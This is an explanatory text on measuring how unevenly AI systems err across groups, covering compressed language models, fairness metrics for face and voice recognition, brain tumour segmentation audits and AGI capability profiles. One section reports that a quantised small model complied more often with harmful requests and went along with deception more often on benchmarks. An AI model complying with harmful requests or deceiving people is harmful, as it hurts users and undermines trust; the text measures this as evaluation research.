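Quantisation nearly halved Qwen2.5-14B's strict score, although the model solved as many problems as before. AWQ, another quantisation method, left DeepSeek-V2-Lite with a strict error of 97.8%, so close to the do-nothing baseline of 100% that a tester would list the category as abandoned. Flexible scoring still found the right number in 45% of the answers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite therefore lost some ability, but far less than the strict score suggests.

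Strict scoring can also hide a loss. Pruning improved the strict score of Qwen2.5-7B by 6.5 points while its flexible score dropped by almost 26. Both scores collapsed for Llama-3.1-8B, so the loss was real. Flexible scoring also makes mistakes, since it may extract an irrelevant number.

Wang and Bagci measured how common format loss is. When moderately damaged models failed to write an answer twice, 83% of the errors broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer, so about two-thirds of the recorded errors were failures of format alone. When the models had to write just the answer, only 0.2% of errors broke the template. In a test of *function calling*, where a model writes an instruction for another program, 68% of the errors caused by damage were format failures, and 77% of those named the right function with the right inputs.

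These template failures still matter to some users, because a program can't run a broken instruction, however sensible its content. But a developer can often fix the format with a small parser or a clearer prompt, whereas lost knowledge needs retraining or milder compression. Wang and Bagci recommend comparing tasks within one answer format and reporting template failures separately from wrong answers.

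A format failure can remove a category from the profile. EQ-Bench asks models to rate the emotions in a dialogue. After one kind of pruning, the scoring program could read only 108 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's answers, down from about 170, and the benchmark returned no score. An average of the remaining benchmarks would have left out one of the model's worst results.

### Refusals after quantisation

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) examined whether quantised models still refuse harmful requests. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 items from each benchmark and used another language model as the judge. The table shows failure rates, where a harmful reply counts as a failure.

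| Benchmark | Original | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (InFoBench) | 16.7% | 17.7% |
| Ordinary user requests (WildChat) | 34.0% | 42.3% |
| Going along with deception (DeceptionBench) | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Complying with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7% | 19.0% |

They compare each benchmark with the original model and use no measure of spread. The relative measures would barely have shown the unevenness, since the CV of the four rates rises from 0.44 to 0.46 and the Gini coefficient from 0.23 to 0.25. The gap widens more clearly, from 28 points to 36. However, none of these summaries deserves much weight, because an unhelpful reply and a deceptive one are different kinds of failure. With 300 items, chance could easily account for the 4-point rise on SORRY-Bench, but it is an unlikely explanation for the 11-point rise on DeceptionBench.

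On multiple-choice tests, the same model's scores changed by at most about five points, and Agnihotri and colleagues found no clear sign that some abilities suffered more than others. The contrast was sharper in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. With 4-bit weights, its accuracy on four multiple-choice tests changed by about five points or less, but the share of programming problems it solved fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, a drop that a profile made only of multiple-choice tests would have missed.

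The smaller model also appeared to lose its safeguards, as its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 57% to 78%. But 42% of its replies were incoherent by a test for repeated phrases, up from 3%, and the judge may have counted some of these as compliant. Of its 450 replies, 349 counted as compliant and 189 were incoherent. Even if every incoherent reply had counted as compliant, 160 of the 261 coherent replies (61%) would still have complied. The original model's rate among coherent replies was at most 58%. So the safeguards did weaken among coherent replies, but perhaps by only a few percentage points instead of 21.

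### Training for the worst group

Developers can also try to prevent uneven errors during training. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all examples. *Worst-group training* instead lowers the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One of their datasets has pictures of water birds and land birds, most of them against a matching background. A network that relies on the background can do well on average but fail on water birds shown on land.

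At first the method made little difference in large networks, because a network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no training loss in any group for the method to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues also stopped the networks from fitting the training data so closely, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points across three datasets.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that worst-group training on the bird pictures raised accuracy in the worst group from 72.6% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. In a test of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.2% to 88.9% and the average fell from 95.6% to 92.9%. Since the average fell while the worst group improved, some of the better-served groups must have lost accuracy. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use, but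 it isn't levelling down for its own sake, because the worst group gained a great deal. Much of the gain may not need a special method, since *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) found that making the groups equally large in the training data worked about as well.

With language models, the group with the highest loss may just have the least predictable text. Worst-group training would then focus on a loss that can't fall much further. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by subtracting a reference model's loss from the loss on each kind of text and using the result to decide how much of each kind to train on. The resulting model predicted every kind of text better than one trained on the standard mixture, including kinds that made up less of its training data. Improving the worst categories therefore doesn't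 always make the best ones worse.

### Training for even accuracy across devices

In *federated learning*, many devices such as phones train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The shared model may suit most devices and fail on a few with unusual data. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, raise each device's loss to a power before adding the losses up:

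total = Σ pₖ Fₖ^(q+1) / (q + 1),

where Fₖ is the average loss on device k and pₖ is its usual weight. Setting q to 0 gives ordinary training. With a larger q, each device's pull on the shared model is multiplied by Fₖ^q. If one device has a loss of 0.2 and another 0.8, the second gets 4 times the extra weight at q = 1 and 1,024 times at q = 5. The same idea made small networks learn all their features, except that here the power applies to a device's average loss and not to single outputs. Levelling down can never lower this total by itself, unlike a variance or a gap.

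On data from sensors that detect vehicles, setting q to 5 cut the variance of accuracy across devices from 291 to 48, so the standard deviation fell from about 17 points to 7. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 69.9% on the least accurate tenth of devices and fell from 95.7% to 94.0% on the most accurate tenth. Average accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% to 87.7%, so relative and absolute measures agree here, and the CV of error fell from about 1.34 to 0.56. The benefit was smaller on a dataset that treats each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays as a device. There, the least accurate tenth gained 2.4 points and the most accurate tenth lost 3.9, though both changes were small compared with the variation between runs.

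Giving extra weight to high losses has another drawback, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ditto*. A device with corrupted data also has a high loss, so the extra weight lets it pull the shared model towards its errors. *Ditto* instead gives each device its own model and keeps it close to the shared one, so that an unusual device can be served well without changing the model for everyone else.

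## Audits of identity verification and medical imaging

Auditors usually can't retrain a working system, and often can't see how it performed before its last update. But for face recognition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes error rates by race, sex and age for large numbers of algorithms. Because of this, face recognition is one of the few fields where researchers have compared different measures of error spread on many real systems.

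### Two kinds of error on very different scales

A face recognition program gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. The *false match rate* is the share of pairs showing different people that the program matches. The *false non-match rate* is the share of pairs showing the same person that it fails to match. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

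A false non-match can lock people out of their accounts, while a false match can let an impostor in or lead the police to the wrong person. Howard and colleagues mention three wrongful arrests reported in the United States in the summer of 2020, all of African American men.

Operators almost always set the threshold so that false matches are much rarer than false non-matches. For one algorithm that Howard and colleagues use as an illustration, the false non-match rate ranges from 1.29% to 6.54% across eight groups, and the false match rate from 0.001% to about 0.05%. The gap between the worst and best groups is much larger for false non-matches (5.25 percentage points) than for false matches (0.049 points). But false matches are proportionally far more uneven, since the worst group's rate is about 50 times the best group's, compared with five times for false non-matches.

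A gap of 0.049 percentage points can still matter because some systems make many comparisons. If police search for a face among 10,000 people from the same group, a false match rate of 0.05% produces five false matches per search on average. A rate of 0.001% produces an average of one false match in every ten searches.

### Three measures and 126 algorithms

Howard and colleagues took their data from a 2019 NIST report on 126 commercial and open-source algorithms, tested on police mugshots. They copied out by hand each algorithm's two error rates for eight groups defined by race and gender. They then compared three measures, each of which has a weight α for false matches and 1 − α for false non-matches:

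- The *Fairness Discrepancy Rate*, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses worst-group gaps. It equals 1 − [α × (gap in false match rates) + (1 − α) × (gap in false non-match rates)].
- The *Inequity Rate*, from NIST, uses max/min ratios. It equals (ratio of false match rates)^α × (ratio of false non-match rates)^(1−α).
- The *Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability* (GARBE), which Howard and colleagues propose, is α × (Gini coefficient of false match rates) + (1 − α) × (Gini coefficient of false non-match rates), with the correction for a small number of groups.

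They judged the measures by three criteria. Both kinds of error should contribute in an intuitive way at ordinary weights and error rates. The measure should have recognisable reference points, most simply a minimum and a maximum. It should also be calculable when a group has no errors.

The difference-based measure fails the first criterion. With equal weights, the algorithm in the illustration scores 0.9735. If the false match rate of its worst group doubled to 0.1%, the score would fall only to 0.9733, while the Inequity Rate would rise from 15.9 to 22.5. Over 95% of the algorithms scored between 0.9 and 1. In the median algorithm, false matches accounted for half of the measured unfairness only when α reached 0.99. A buyer who set α to 0.9 to emphasize false matches would still get a ranking based mostly on false non-matches.

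The ratio-based measure puts the two types of error on more similar scales. The ratio was typically 40 to 50 for false matches and 4 to 9 for false non-matches. With equal weights, the measure ranged from 2.4 to 26.4. The measure has no upper limit, however, and it is undefined if any group has no errors of one type.

With equal weights, GARBE ranged from 0.165 to 0.618. The median Gini coefficient was 0.74 for false matches and 0.33 for false non-matches, so false matches were proportionally more uneven, yet they had carried almost no weight in the difference-based measure.

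| | Fairness Discrepancy Rate | Inequity Rate | GARBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if all groups are equal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Values for the 126 algorithms, equal weights | over 95% between 0.9 and 1 | 2.4 to 26.4 | 0.165 to 0.618 |
| Both errors contribute intuitively | no | yes | yes |
| Has fixed limits | yes | no | yes |
| Works if a group has no errors | yes | no | yes |

GARBE meets all three criteria, but Howard and colleagues devised both the criteria and the measure. The criteria cover how easy a number is to read, not whether it would reveal that a system works badly for some group. GARBE also can't be calculated when no group has any false matches, as in a system that rejects everyone, because the Gini coefficient then requires dividing zero by zero.

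### Choosing from a frontier

Howard and colleagues plot each algorithm's GARBE against its overall false non-match rate, and don't recommend choosing an algorithm by GARBE alone. They keep only the algorithms on the *Pareto frontier*, those that no other algorithm beats on both accuracy and evenness. This left nine of the 126 algorithms, six of which had an overall false non-match rate below 1%.

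DiDi's algorithm, the most accurate of the six, wrongly rejected about 0.22% of genuine pairs and had a GARBE of about 0.54. Intellifusion's wrongly rejected about 0.38% and had a GARBE of about 0.37. Choosing Intellifusion's more even algorithm would cause about 16 more false rejections in every 10,000 genuine attempts. Howard and colleagues leave that choice to the system's designers.

The frontier doesn't show whether any group would be better off with the more even algorithm, since GARBE can fall just because results get worse for the groups that had been served best. A nearly useless system can also be on the frontier if it has the lowest GARBE of all, so it makes sense to set a minimum accuracy first.

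### A less accurate system that looks fairer

In *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics for the Evaluation of Automatic Speaker Verification Fairness*, Chouchane, Busch and colleagues (2024) applied the same measures and criteria to systems that recognise people by voice. They tested five systems on speakers of nine nationalities. At a threshold giving a false match rate of 0.1%, they could calculate the Inequity Rate for only one system, because each of the others had at least one nationality with no false matches. Across thresholds giving false match rates from 0.1% to 10%, they could calculate only 8.6% of the Inequity Rate's values, some of which reached 200. They concluded, as Howard and colleagues had, that only GARBE met all three criteria.

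They also found that the fairest system by GARBE, ResNetSE34L, was the least accurate of the five. They describe this as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but their error rates for each nationality can be used to examine it more closely. The table compares ResNetSE34L with the most accurate system, ERes2Net, each at the threshold where its two error rates are about equal. The measures of spread are calculated from the published rates with α = 0.5.

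| | ERes2Net | ResNetSE34L | More even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 1.18% | 3.01% | |
| False match rate, lowest and highest | 0.18%, 2.31% | 0.86%, 5.53% | |
| False non-match rate, lowest and highest | 0.09%, 2.81% | 0.09%, 8.11% | |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 0.976 | 0.937 | ERes2Net |
| Inequity Rate | 20.0 | 24.1 | ERes2Net |
| GARBE | 0.44 | 0.37 | ResNetSE34L |
| GARBE of correct decisions instead of errors | 0.005 | 0.012 | ERes2Net |

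At these thresholds, ERes2Net was at least as accurate as ResNetSE34L for every nationality on both kinds of error, so there is no trade-off between them. ERes2Net has the higher GARBE, which rates it as less fair, only because its errors fell by a larger proportion for some nationalities than for others. The order reverses when the Gini coefficients are calculated from correct decisions instead of errors, as it can for any relative measure.

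The difference-based measure, which does worst on the first of the three criteria, gives the more sensible answer here. The two kinds of error are about equally common at these thresholds, so neither dominates the result. The Inequity Rate also favours ERes2Net, but that result is less reliable because both systems' lowest false non-match rate, 0.09%, comes from only two errors.

The sample also limits what any of these measures can show about nationality. Each nationality had eight speakers with 24 recordings each, which gives 276 same-speaker pairs per person and 2,208 per nationality. ResNetSE34L's false non-match rate of 8.11% for German speakers is about 179 errors, which could all come from one speaker with an unusually variable voice.

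### An international standard and NIST's practice

ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024), an international standard for biometric testing, provides two measures for comparing two groups: the difference and the ratio of their error rates. For more than two groups, it provides the Gini coefficient and the largest error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. According to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*, Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard, two of the researchers who proposed GARBE, edited the standard.

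Much of the standard covers how to run a test. Testers must write down beforehand which groups and measures they will use, how large a difference they are looking for and how many people they need. They shouldn't guess people's ethnicity or gender from the photos under test, because a flaw such as lens distortion could affect both the guess and the match. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of inequality, but regulators and buyers can set their own. ISO and IEC already list it as due for revision.

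The max/geometric-mean ratio came from NIST. For K groups it is

max xᵢ / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_K)^(1/K).

In the 20-category example, this ratio is about 10 for the new version and 1 for the old one. It depends less on the best group's error rate than the max/min ratio does. If the lowest of eight error rates fell to a tenth of its value, the max/min ratio would rise tenfold, but this ratio would rise by only about a third. It still becomes infinite if any group has no errors, because the product of the error rates is then zero.

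Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes a 2022 draft report in which NIST found no measure perfectly suited to its results and treated this ratio as the leading candidate. Nearly all the algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but for false matches the scores ran from just over 6 to over 300. One company's algorithm scored 1.01 for false non-matches, close to perfect equality, and 20.63 for false matches. An algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group and a low rate for another can look worse than one that is less accurate for both, as ERes2Net does under GARBE, and the draft also discussed how to avoid this.

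NIST has since stopped relying on one number. The tables in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, list each algorithm's overall false non-match rate first, so that readers can start with the more accurate algorithms. The lowest and highest group rates come next, followed by five measures of spread: the max/min ratio, the highest rate divided by the ordinary mean and by the geometric mean, the average distance from the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale, and the Gini coefficient. For false matches, the groups are the 50 combinations of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. (NIST describes its Gini coefficient as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean. Taken literally, this is twice the usual value, so the figures need care when compared with others.)

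Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) report in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that most research papers still give each group's accuracy at the threshold that works best for that group. This makes a system look fairer than it is, because a passport gate normally applies one threshold to everyone. Their main measure is the standard's corrected Gini coefficient at a single threshold, and they include the older figures only for comparison.

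### Language models that compare faces

Developers have also begun to verify faces with general-purpose language models that accept images. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, showed pairs of photos to nine small open models and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that both showed the same person. They dropped one model because it gave only two different scores, and tested the other eight on two collections of faces. IJB-C has many photos and video frames of each person to compare, and RFW has equal numbers of pairs from four ethnic groups.

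They calculated four measures of spread from the ethnic groups' false match rates. The table shows some of the results at each model's *equal error rate*, the point where false matches and false non-matches are equally common overall. A model that guesses at random has an equal error rate of 50%.

| Test and model | Equal error rate | Gap | Max/min | Max/geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
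| IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 2.0 points | 1.53 | 1.33 | 0.092 |
| IJB-C, Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 3.3 points | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.064 |
| IJB-C, Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 10.3 points | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0.059 |
| RFW, FaceLLM-8B | 29.5% | 47.8 points | 4.76 | 2.31 | 0.293 |
| RFW, Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.4% | 16.8 points | 2.98 | 1.51 | 0.176 |
| RFW, Ovis1.5 | 49.2% | 7.3 points | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.020 |

On IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B, the only model trained specially for faces, looks fairest by the gap, while the two less accurate models look fairer by all three relative measures. On RFW, Ovis1.5 looks fairest by all four measures, although its equal error rate was between 45% and 53% for each of the four ethnic groups, which is little better than guessing. Öztürk and colleagues point out that such a model appears fair because its error rates are high for everyone.

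FaceLLM-8B's poor results on RFW reveal a problem. The published figures imply that, at a single threshold, it wrongly matched about 13% of pairs of different people in its best group and about 61% in its worst. But Ovis1.5, at its own threshold, wrongly matched at least two-thirds of such pairs in every group, so judged by this error alone, FaceLLM-8B did better even in its worst group.

At stricter thresholds, the results mostly reflect chance. For every model that could reach an overall false match rate of 0.1%, at least one ethnic group had a rate at or near zero, which made both ratios infinite. The Gini coefficient could still be calculated, but it depended on a few errors. On RFW, FaceLLM-8B reached 0.750, the highest value possible for four groups without the small-sample correction. All its false matches were therefore in one group, but the published gap implies only about six of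 them among that group's 3,000 pairs of different people. Four false matches, three in one group and one in another, would produce Qwen2-VL-7B's coefficient of 0.625.

Leaving out the correction also affects the comparison between gender and ethnicity. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that gender disparities were smaller than ethnic disparities for all models and thresholds. At a false match rate of 10% on IJB-C, the highest Gini coefficient among the models was 0.123 for gender and 0.172 for ethnicity. But the uncorrected coefficient can reach only 0.5 with two gender groups, compared with 0.75 with four ethnic groups. With the correction, the values become 0.246 for gender and 0.229 for ethnicity. Even without it, Idefics3-8B was more uneven by gender (0.100) than by ethnicity (0.070). The general conclusion is therefore too strong, although gender differences were small for FaceLLM-8B.

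### Testing each group against a margin

Another approach is to identify groups whose error rates differ from the overall rate by more than chance would explain. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, did this for five products that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. The paper replaces the products' names with animal names. In the study, 3,991 people in the United States tried all five products on their own phones. An error meant that a product rejected a genuine person.

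The researchers set each product's margin using the bootstrap with 1,000 resamples. In each resample, they recorded the largest difference between any group's resampled error rate and its measured rate. The margin was the 97.5th percentile of these differences. They classified a product as inequitable if any group's error rate differed from the overall rate by more than this margin.

Using the largest distance makes the margin wide enough for all 13 groups at once. The groups covered race or ethnicity, gender, age and skin tone. If a tester instead ran a separate, independent test on each group at the usual 5% level, a perfectly even product would have a 49% chance of failing at least one.

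| Product | Overall error rate | Margin | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 points | none |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 points | none |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander (fewer errors) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 points | Black or African American; darkest skin tones (more errors) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 points | none |

Unlike a Gini coefficient, this method identifies which groups differ and accounts for sample size. But like the measures of spread, it doesn't reflect the overall error rate, so Hedgehog passes even though it rejected more than half of genuine users. Fatima and colleagues call Hedgehog the least reliable of the five because of its overall error rate.

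A wide margin also makes it easier for a product to pass. A group with an error rate of 22% would be outside Dingo's limits but within Badger's. Fatima and colleagues note that several other products came close to the upper limit for the darkest skin tones, a fairly small group of 576 people. A larger sample might have put more products outside the limits.

### Brain tumour scans

Medical audits are rarer. A review cited in *Fairboard* found that 95.5% of 691 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration came with no information on the demographics of the patients used to test them. *Fairboard* attempts a fuller audit of 18 open-source models that outline brain tumours on scans, most of them entries in a yearly competition between 2018 and 2023. The models outlined tumours for 648 patients from two American hospitals, producing 11,664 outlines. The analysis excluded 72 patients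 whose reference outlines showed only swelling, leaving 576.

*Fairboard* treats each patient as a category. It compares every outline with an expert's, using seven scores for each of four tumour regions. The best known is the *Dice score*, which is 0 if two outlines don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. For each model and score, *Fairboard* calculates seven inequality indices across patients, including the Gini coefficient, the Theil index and the CV, and ranks the models by the results.

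More accurate models tended to perform more evenly. The runner-up in the 2023 competition ranked first on both accuracy and equality. That model, the other two from 2023 and the 2021 winner took the top four places in the combined ranking, regardless of how it weighted accuracy and equality. *Fairboard* calls the relationship imperfect and stresses that no model guarantees equal performance.

#### How much the ceiling explains

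Five of the seven scores, including Dice, can't exceed 1. *Fairboard* calculates the indices from the scores rather than from how far they fall short of 1, so the indices have less room to vary as a model improves. The Gini coefficient of the scores can be at most 0.30 when their average is 0.70, and at most 0.10 when it is 0.90.

The table shows the effect for three invented models.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
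|---|---|---|---|
| Dice scores | 0.60 for half the patients, 0.80 for half | 0.867 for half, 0.933 for half | 0.95 for 99%, 0 for 1% |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| CV of scores | 0.143 | 0.037 | 0.101 |
| Gini coefficient of scores | 0.071 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| CV of errors (1 − score) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.59 |
| Normalised spread | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Model D has one-third of model C's error for every patient. The errors are in the same proportions in both models, but the CV of the scores is almost three-quarters lower for model D. Reducing every patient's error by the same proportion always improves a model's position in an equality ranking based on scores.

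Model E misses the tumour completely in 1% of patients, which would be about six of the 576. Yet it has the lowest Gini coefficient of the three models and a lower CV of scores than model C. The CV of errors and the normalised spread both reflect these failures. A model could in principle rank near the top for both accuracy and equality while failing some patients completely.

The ceiling can't explain the whole result, however. Two of the seven scores are distances between the model's outline and the expert's, so lower is better and there is no upper limit. A model that reduced every distance by the same proportion would keep the same CV. *Fairboard* reports that more accurate models were generally more even on all seven scores, which suggests that at least some of the newer models reduced their largest errors by a greater proportion than their smaller ones. The scores for each patient are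 public, so anyone could settle this by ranking the models again on errors or normalised spread.

Two smaller choices also affect the ranking. The CV counts twice, since two of the seven indices depend only on it. *Fairboard* also shifts some distributions so that their lowest value is almost zero, because some indices are undefined at zero. The shift changes very little if the lowest score is already zero, but it would turn model C's scores of 0.60 and 0.80 into about 0 and 0.20, and raise their CV from 0.14 to 1.

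The choice between scores and errors may also help explain why audits disagree about how accuracy relates to fairness. Chouchane and colleagues calculated relative measures from errors and found that the least accurate system was the fairest. *Fairboard* mostly used scores and found that the most accurate models were the most even. In each case, the choice of scale favours the result found. Other causes are possible, though. NIST (2019) reported that, in searches of a mugshot database, the algorithms with the most equal false positive rates were also among the most accurate.

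#### Differences between patients and between models

*Fairboard* also estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the patient and how much from the model. It first accounts for six facts about each patient, such as age, sex and diagnosis, and then divides the remaining variance into three parts:

patient's share = patient variance / (patient variance + model variance + residual variance).

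The model's share is defined in the same way. The patient's share ranged from 31% to 72%, depending on the tumour region and the score, and the model's from 4% to 22%. Some scans were therefore difficult for most of the models, and switching models would have helped those patients relatively little. The six facts explained 2% to 28% of the total variance.

The share of variance attributed to the model depends on which models *Fairboard* included. Most were strong competition entries, and adding a few poor ones would have raised that share. If one model failed on a type of patient that the others handled well, the failure would add little to either the model's share or the patient's. Most of it would appear in the residual variance, which was at least 47% for the score with the lowest patient share. Individual models could therefore fail on particular kinds of patients even when the patient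 share is large.

Among the six facts, diagnosis had some of the largest effects. Dice scores for patients with tumours other than glioblastoma, the most common type in the data, were 1.37 standard deviations lower for one tumour region and 1.05 lower for another. Sex had a much smaller effect, so an audit that compared only men with women would have missed most of the unevenness. Men's scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher on the whole tumour. Age had no clear effect.

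### Why audits rarely establish causes

The models' Dice scores were 0.33 to 0.77 standard deviations lower for patients who had only a biopsy than for those whose surgeons removed the whole visible tumour. The larger of the two hospital datasets contains only scans taken before surgery, so the operation can't have caused the models' errors there. *Fairboard* suggests that tumours with unclear edges are hard for both models and surgeons. If so, having only a biopsy is a sign of a difficult tumour, and a developer who tried to fix a bias against biopsy patients would be working on the wrong problem.

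The experts' outlines are uncertain too. *Fairboard* cites earlier work in which experts' outlines of one tumour region matched each other with a Dice score of only about 0.75 to 0.85. If experts disagree more about some kinds of tumour, a model will seem to do worse on those even if its outlines are just as good. Some of the models may also have trained on some of the test patients, and *Fairboard* lacked the complete records needed to account for this. Only 55 of the 576 patients had a tumour other than glioblastoma, so the estimates for these patients are less certain.

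Errors in face recognition can come from the photography rather than the algorithm. NIST explains that underexposed photos of dark-skinned people, overexposed photos of fair-skinned people and cameras at the wrong height for very tall or short people can raise false non-match rates. False match rates vary between groups even when the photos are good, possibly because some groups were under-represented in the training data. Two systems with the same error profile may therefore need different fixes, such as better lighting for one and retraining for the other.

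The choice of test photos can change which group has the highest error rate. Öztürk and colleagues tested the same eight models on two datasets, IJB-C and RFW. White people had the highest equal error rate for five of the models on IJB-C, while African people had the highest for all eight on RFW. IJB-C provided about 20 images per person on average, and RFW fewer than four. The datasets' pairs also differ in difficulty. Linghu and colleagues note that RFW uses the hardest pairs of different people within each ethnic group.

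Testing a whole product makes it harder still to find the cause. Fatima and colleagues counted a rejection as an error whether the fault was in the photo, the document check, the face comparison or the test for a live person. They also included only people who finished with all five products, and those who gave up may have had more trouble. The ISO/IEC standard recognises this difficulty. Laboratory tests can change one condition while holding the others fixed, which makes a difference easier to explain. Tests of systems in everyday use show what people experience, but the differences they find often can't be traced to a single cause.

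## Capability profiles of general-purpose AI systems

An audit of face recognition covers one task, and people mostly agree on what counts as a mistake. General-purpose AI systems do thousands of tasks and can excel at one but fail at another that looks no harder. Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*. To measure it, a tester must decide which abilities to list, how to score each one and how much each should count.

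### Ten abilities and their average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of human test scores. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score. The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models as percentages.

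| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | 27 | 57 |

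GPT-4 scored 0 in four categories, and GPT-5 scored 0 in one, storing new information from one session to the next. If a system that does nothing would also score 0, the models did no better than that in these categories.

Whether GPT-5 is more jagged than GPT-4 depends on the measure. The next table treats the distance from 100 as the error.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 73% | 43% |
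| Worst-group gap | 80 points | 100 points |
| Standard deviation | 27 points | 31 points |
| CV of errors | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| CV of scores | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Normalised spread | 0.60 | 0.63 |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, but the CV of the errors doubled and the CV of the scores almost halved. Normalised spread, which treats scores and errors alike, hardly changed.

These profiles are out of date, but newer ones are hard to find. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relied on the published scores.

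### The coherence-based measure

An average lets strength in mathematics make up for having no memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and proposes replacing the average with a family of *generalised means*. For scores s₁, …, sₙ, the generalised mean is

M(p) = [ (1/n) Σ sᵢ^p ]^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean of the scores is the plain average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches negative infinity it approaches the lowest score. The smaller p is, the less a high score can compensate for a low one.

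Fourati's coherence-based measure is the area under the curve of M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1, divided by 2 so that a system scoring 100 on everything gets an overall score of 100.

The table shows three invented systems with four abilities each.

| Scores | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Lowest score | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
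| 80, 80, 80, 10 | 62.5 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 29.1 | 10 | 47 |
| 80, 80, 80, 0 | 60 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

The first and third systems have the same average. But a single ability at zero makes the generalised mean zero whenever p is 0 or less, so only the upper half of the range, where p is positive, contributes to the third system's coherence measure. Raising that ability from 0 to 10 adds 2.5 points to the average and 28 to the coherence measure.

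On the ten abilities, GPT-4 scored 7 and GPT-5 scored 24. (The plain average for GPT-5 in this calculation was 58, a point higher than in the table above.)

#### A very small number with a large effect

Zero can't be raised to a negative power, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and the results depend heavily on which number is used. The published geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16, which fits a replacement of 0.0001 on the 100-point scale, although the true geometric mean of a list containing a zero is 0. With a replacement of 1, the geometric mean would be about 39 and the coherence measure about 36. With a true zero, the coherence measure would be about 22.

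An ordinary test cannot distinguish a true score of zero from a low one, since a model that fails all 20 items could still have a true score of 16%. GPT-5's geometric mean would be 51 if its zero were replaced with 16.

Fourati also compares the results with other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. These scores are closer to GPT-5's 24 than to its plain average. This is weak support, because a model can score low on a single hard benchmark for reasons unrelated to balance.

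### Can other abilities make up for a missing one?

The argument for the coherence-based measure is that abilities depend on one another. Fourati points out that poor working memory limits reasoning in people, and that the weakest part often limits a complex machine. An AI system that can't store anything new would struggle in a job that takes people several months to learn, however good it is at mathematics.

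But this argument doesn't apply equally to every ability. A deaf adult might score 0 on auditory processing and so have a geometric mean of 0, and nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Abilities may also be less closely connected in AI systems than in people. *ReLE* (2026), a test of Chinese language models, measured 22 kinds of ability and found that the average correlation between two of them across models was only 0.26. (*ReLE* reports one minus this correlation as an index of unevenness. The index would be 0 if every model were jagged in the same way, so it can't describe a single model's profile.)

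#### Changing the list

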